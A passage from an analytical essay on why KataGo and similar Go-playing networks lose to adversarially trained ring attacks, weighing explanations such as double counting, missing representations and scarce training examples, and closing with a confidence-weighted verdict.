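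The transformer's failure weakens the double-counting hypothesis but doesn't refute it, because a transformer can still learn to pass totals from neighbour to neighbour if that works in nearly all its training games. Suppose, for illustration, that the transformer had a 50% chance of failing if double counting is the cause in convolutional networks, and an 80% chance if the cause is more general. The 70% probability Wu gives the hypothesis would then fall to about 59%.

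### One missing rule, many gaps or too few examples

Tseng and colleagues conclude that Go programs fail to represent ring shapes, which amateurs learn easily. A single missing rule would explain why almost every reliable adversary they trained ended up using some form of ring attack, and why opening the ring removes the error. Human players find the variants much alike and about equally easy to defend against.

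The defended networks, however, behaved as if each variant were a new problem. They learned to handle one kind of ring but lost to another of a different size or with different stones inside. Wu replied to the newer attacks that we shouldn't read much into which variant an adversary finds, because there are combinatorially many possible ring fights. The ring may have a large eye, a small one or none. The group inside it may be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may be racing to capture an outside group, trying to make eyes of its own, or both. Those three features alone give 27 kinds of fight, before we vary the ring's size, the number of liberties or the repeated captures known as ko, and an adversary has to find only one kind that the network plays badly.

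These two readings are more compatible than they seem. A general method for judging closed groups would let a network handle most of the 27 kinds at once, but without one the network has to learn them separately, and training on one kind would barely affect the others. The separate channels for ladders in Leela Zero are weak evidence that networks learn this way.

A shortage of examples probably explains how the weakness arose, but is a less convincing explanation for why the weakness persists. In the nine-round contest, the share of training games against a ring attacker was over 200 times the share that KataGo first devoted to ring positions, and the final network was still vulnerable. But each round added games against a single adversary that mostly made one kind of ring. The networks therefore saw little variety, and we can't tell from the contest what training on thousands of different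 ring fights would achieve.

Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a fully robust program. This would take a lot of computation, since training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defences. They also suggest methods that train against populations of opponents or aim for an equilibrium, which might discover such attacks without help. Nobody seems to have tested these methods against the ring attack in full-size Go.

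### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

As of October 2026, the latest KataGo network with published attack results appears to be the one from May 2024. KataGo has changed a good deal since then. Public training was still going on when version 1.16.5 came out in May 2026, and by early August 2026 the project had released transformer-based networks. *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from AI Sensei, which sells game analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights but doesn't mention rings of stones.

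Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview that was online in August 2026, still lists circular groups among the things Go programs struggle with. The newest networks are probably better at circular groups than those of 2024, but their greater strength is not evidence that they are safe from a newly trained adversary. The vision transformer's losses are a reason to doubt that the new design alone would protect them.

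### Verdict

KataGo most likely loses to ring attacks because of a broken internal representation: its network doesn't encode whether a large closed group is safe, at least in any form that its outputs can use. Its value estimates are wrong until shortly before the capture. Enormous searches don't reliably correct them, but opening the ring does, and retraining fixes one variant of the attack at a time. We would expect almost none of this if the network encoded the group's safety correctly and just played weakly. About 90% confidence in this diagnosis seems reasonable for the networks up to May 2024.

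The remaining doubt is mostly about the inner layers. A middle layer might encode the ring's danger correctly and later layers might lose that information, which would count as weak play. If a probe for ring safety worked on rings unlike those used to fit it, that would be strong evidence for this explanation, especially if retraining only the value output then corrected the program's estimates.

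Double counting is the best available explanation of the mechanism, but it is only slightly more likely than not to be right. As Wu has suggested, eyes would give the cleanest test, because a second eye makes a one-eyed group safe from capture. If the network's activity for a closed ring with one eye matched its activity for a group with two, and opening the ring restored the correct count, the hypothesis would be hard to doubt.
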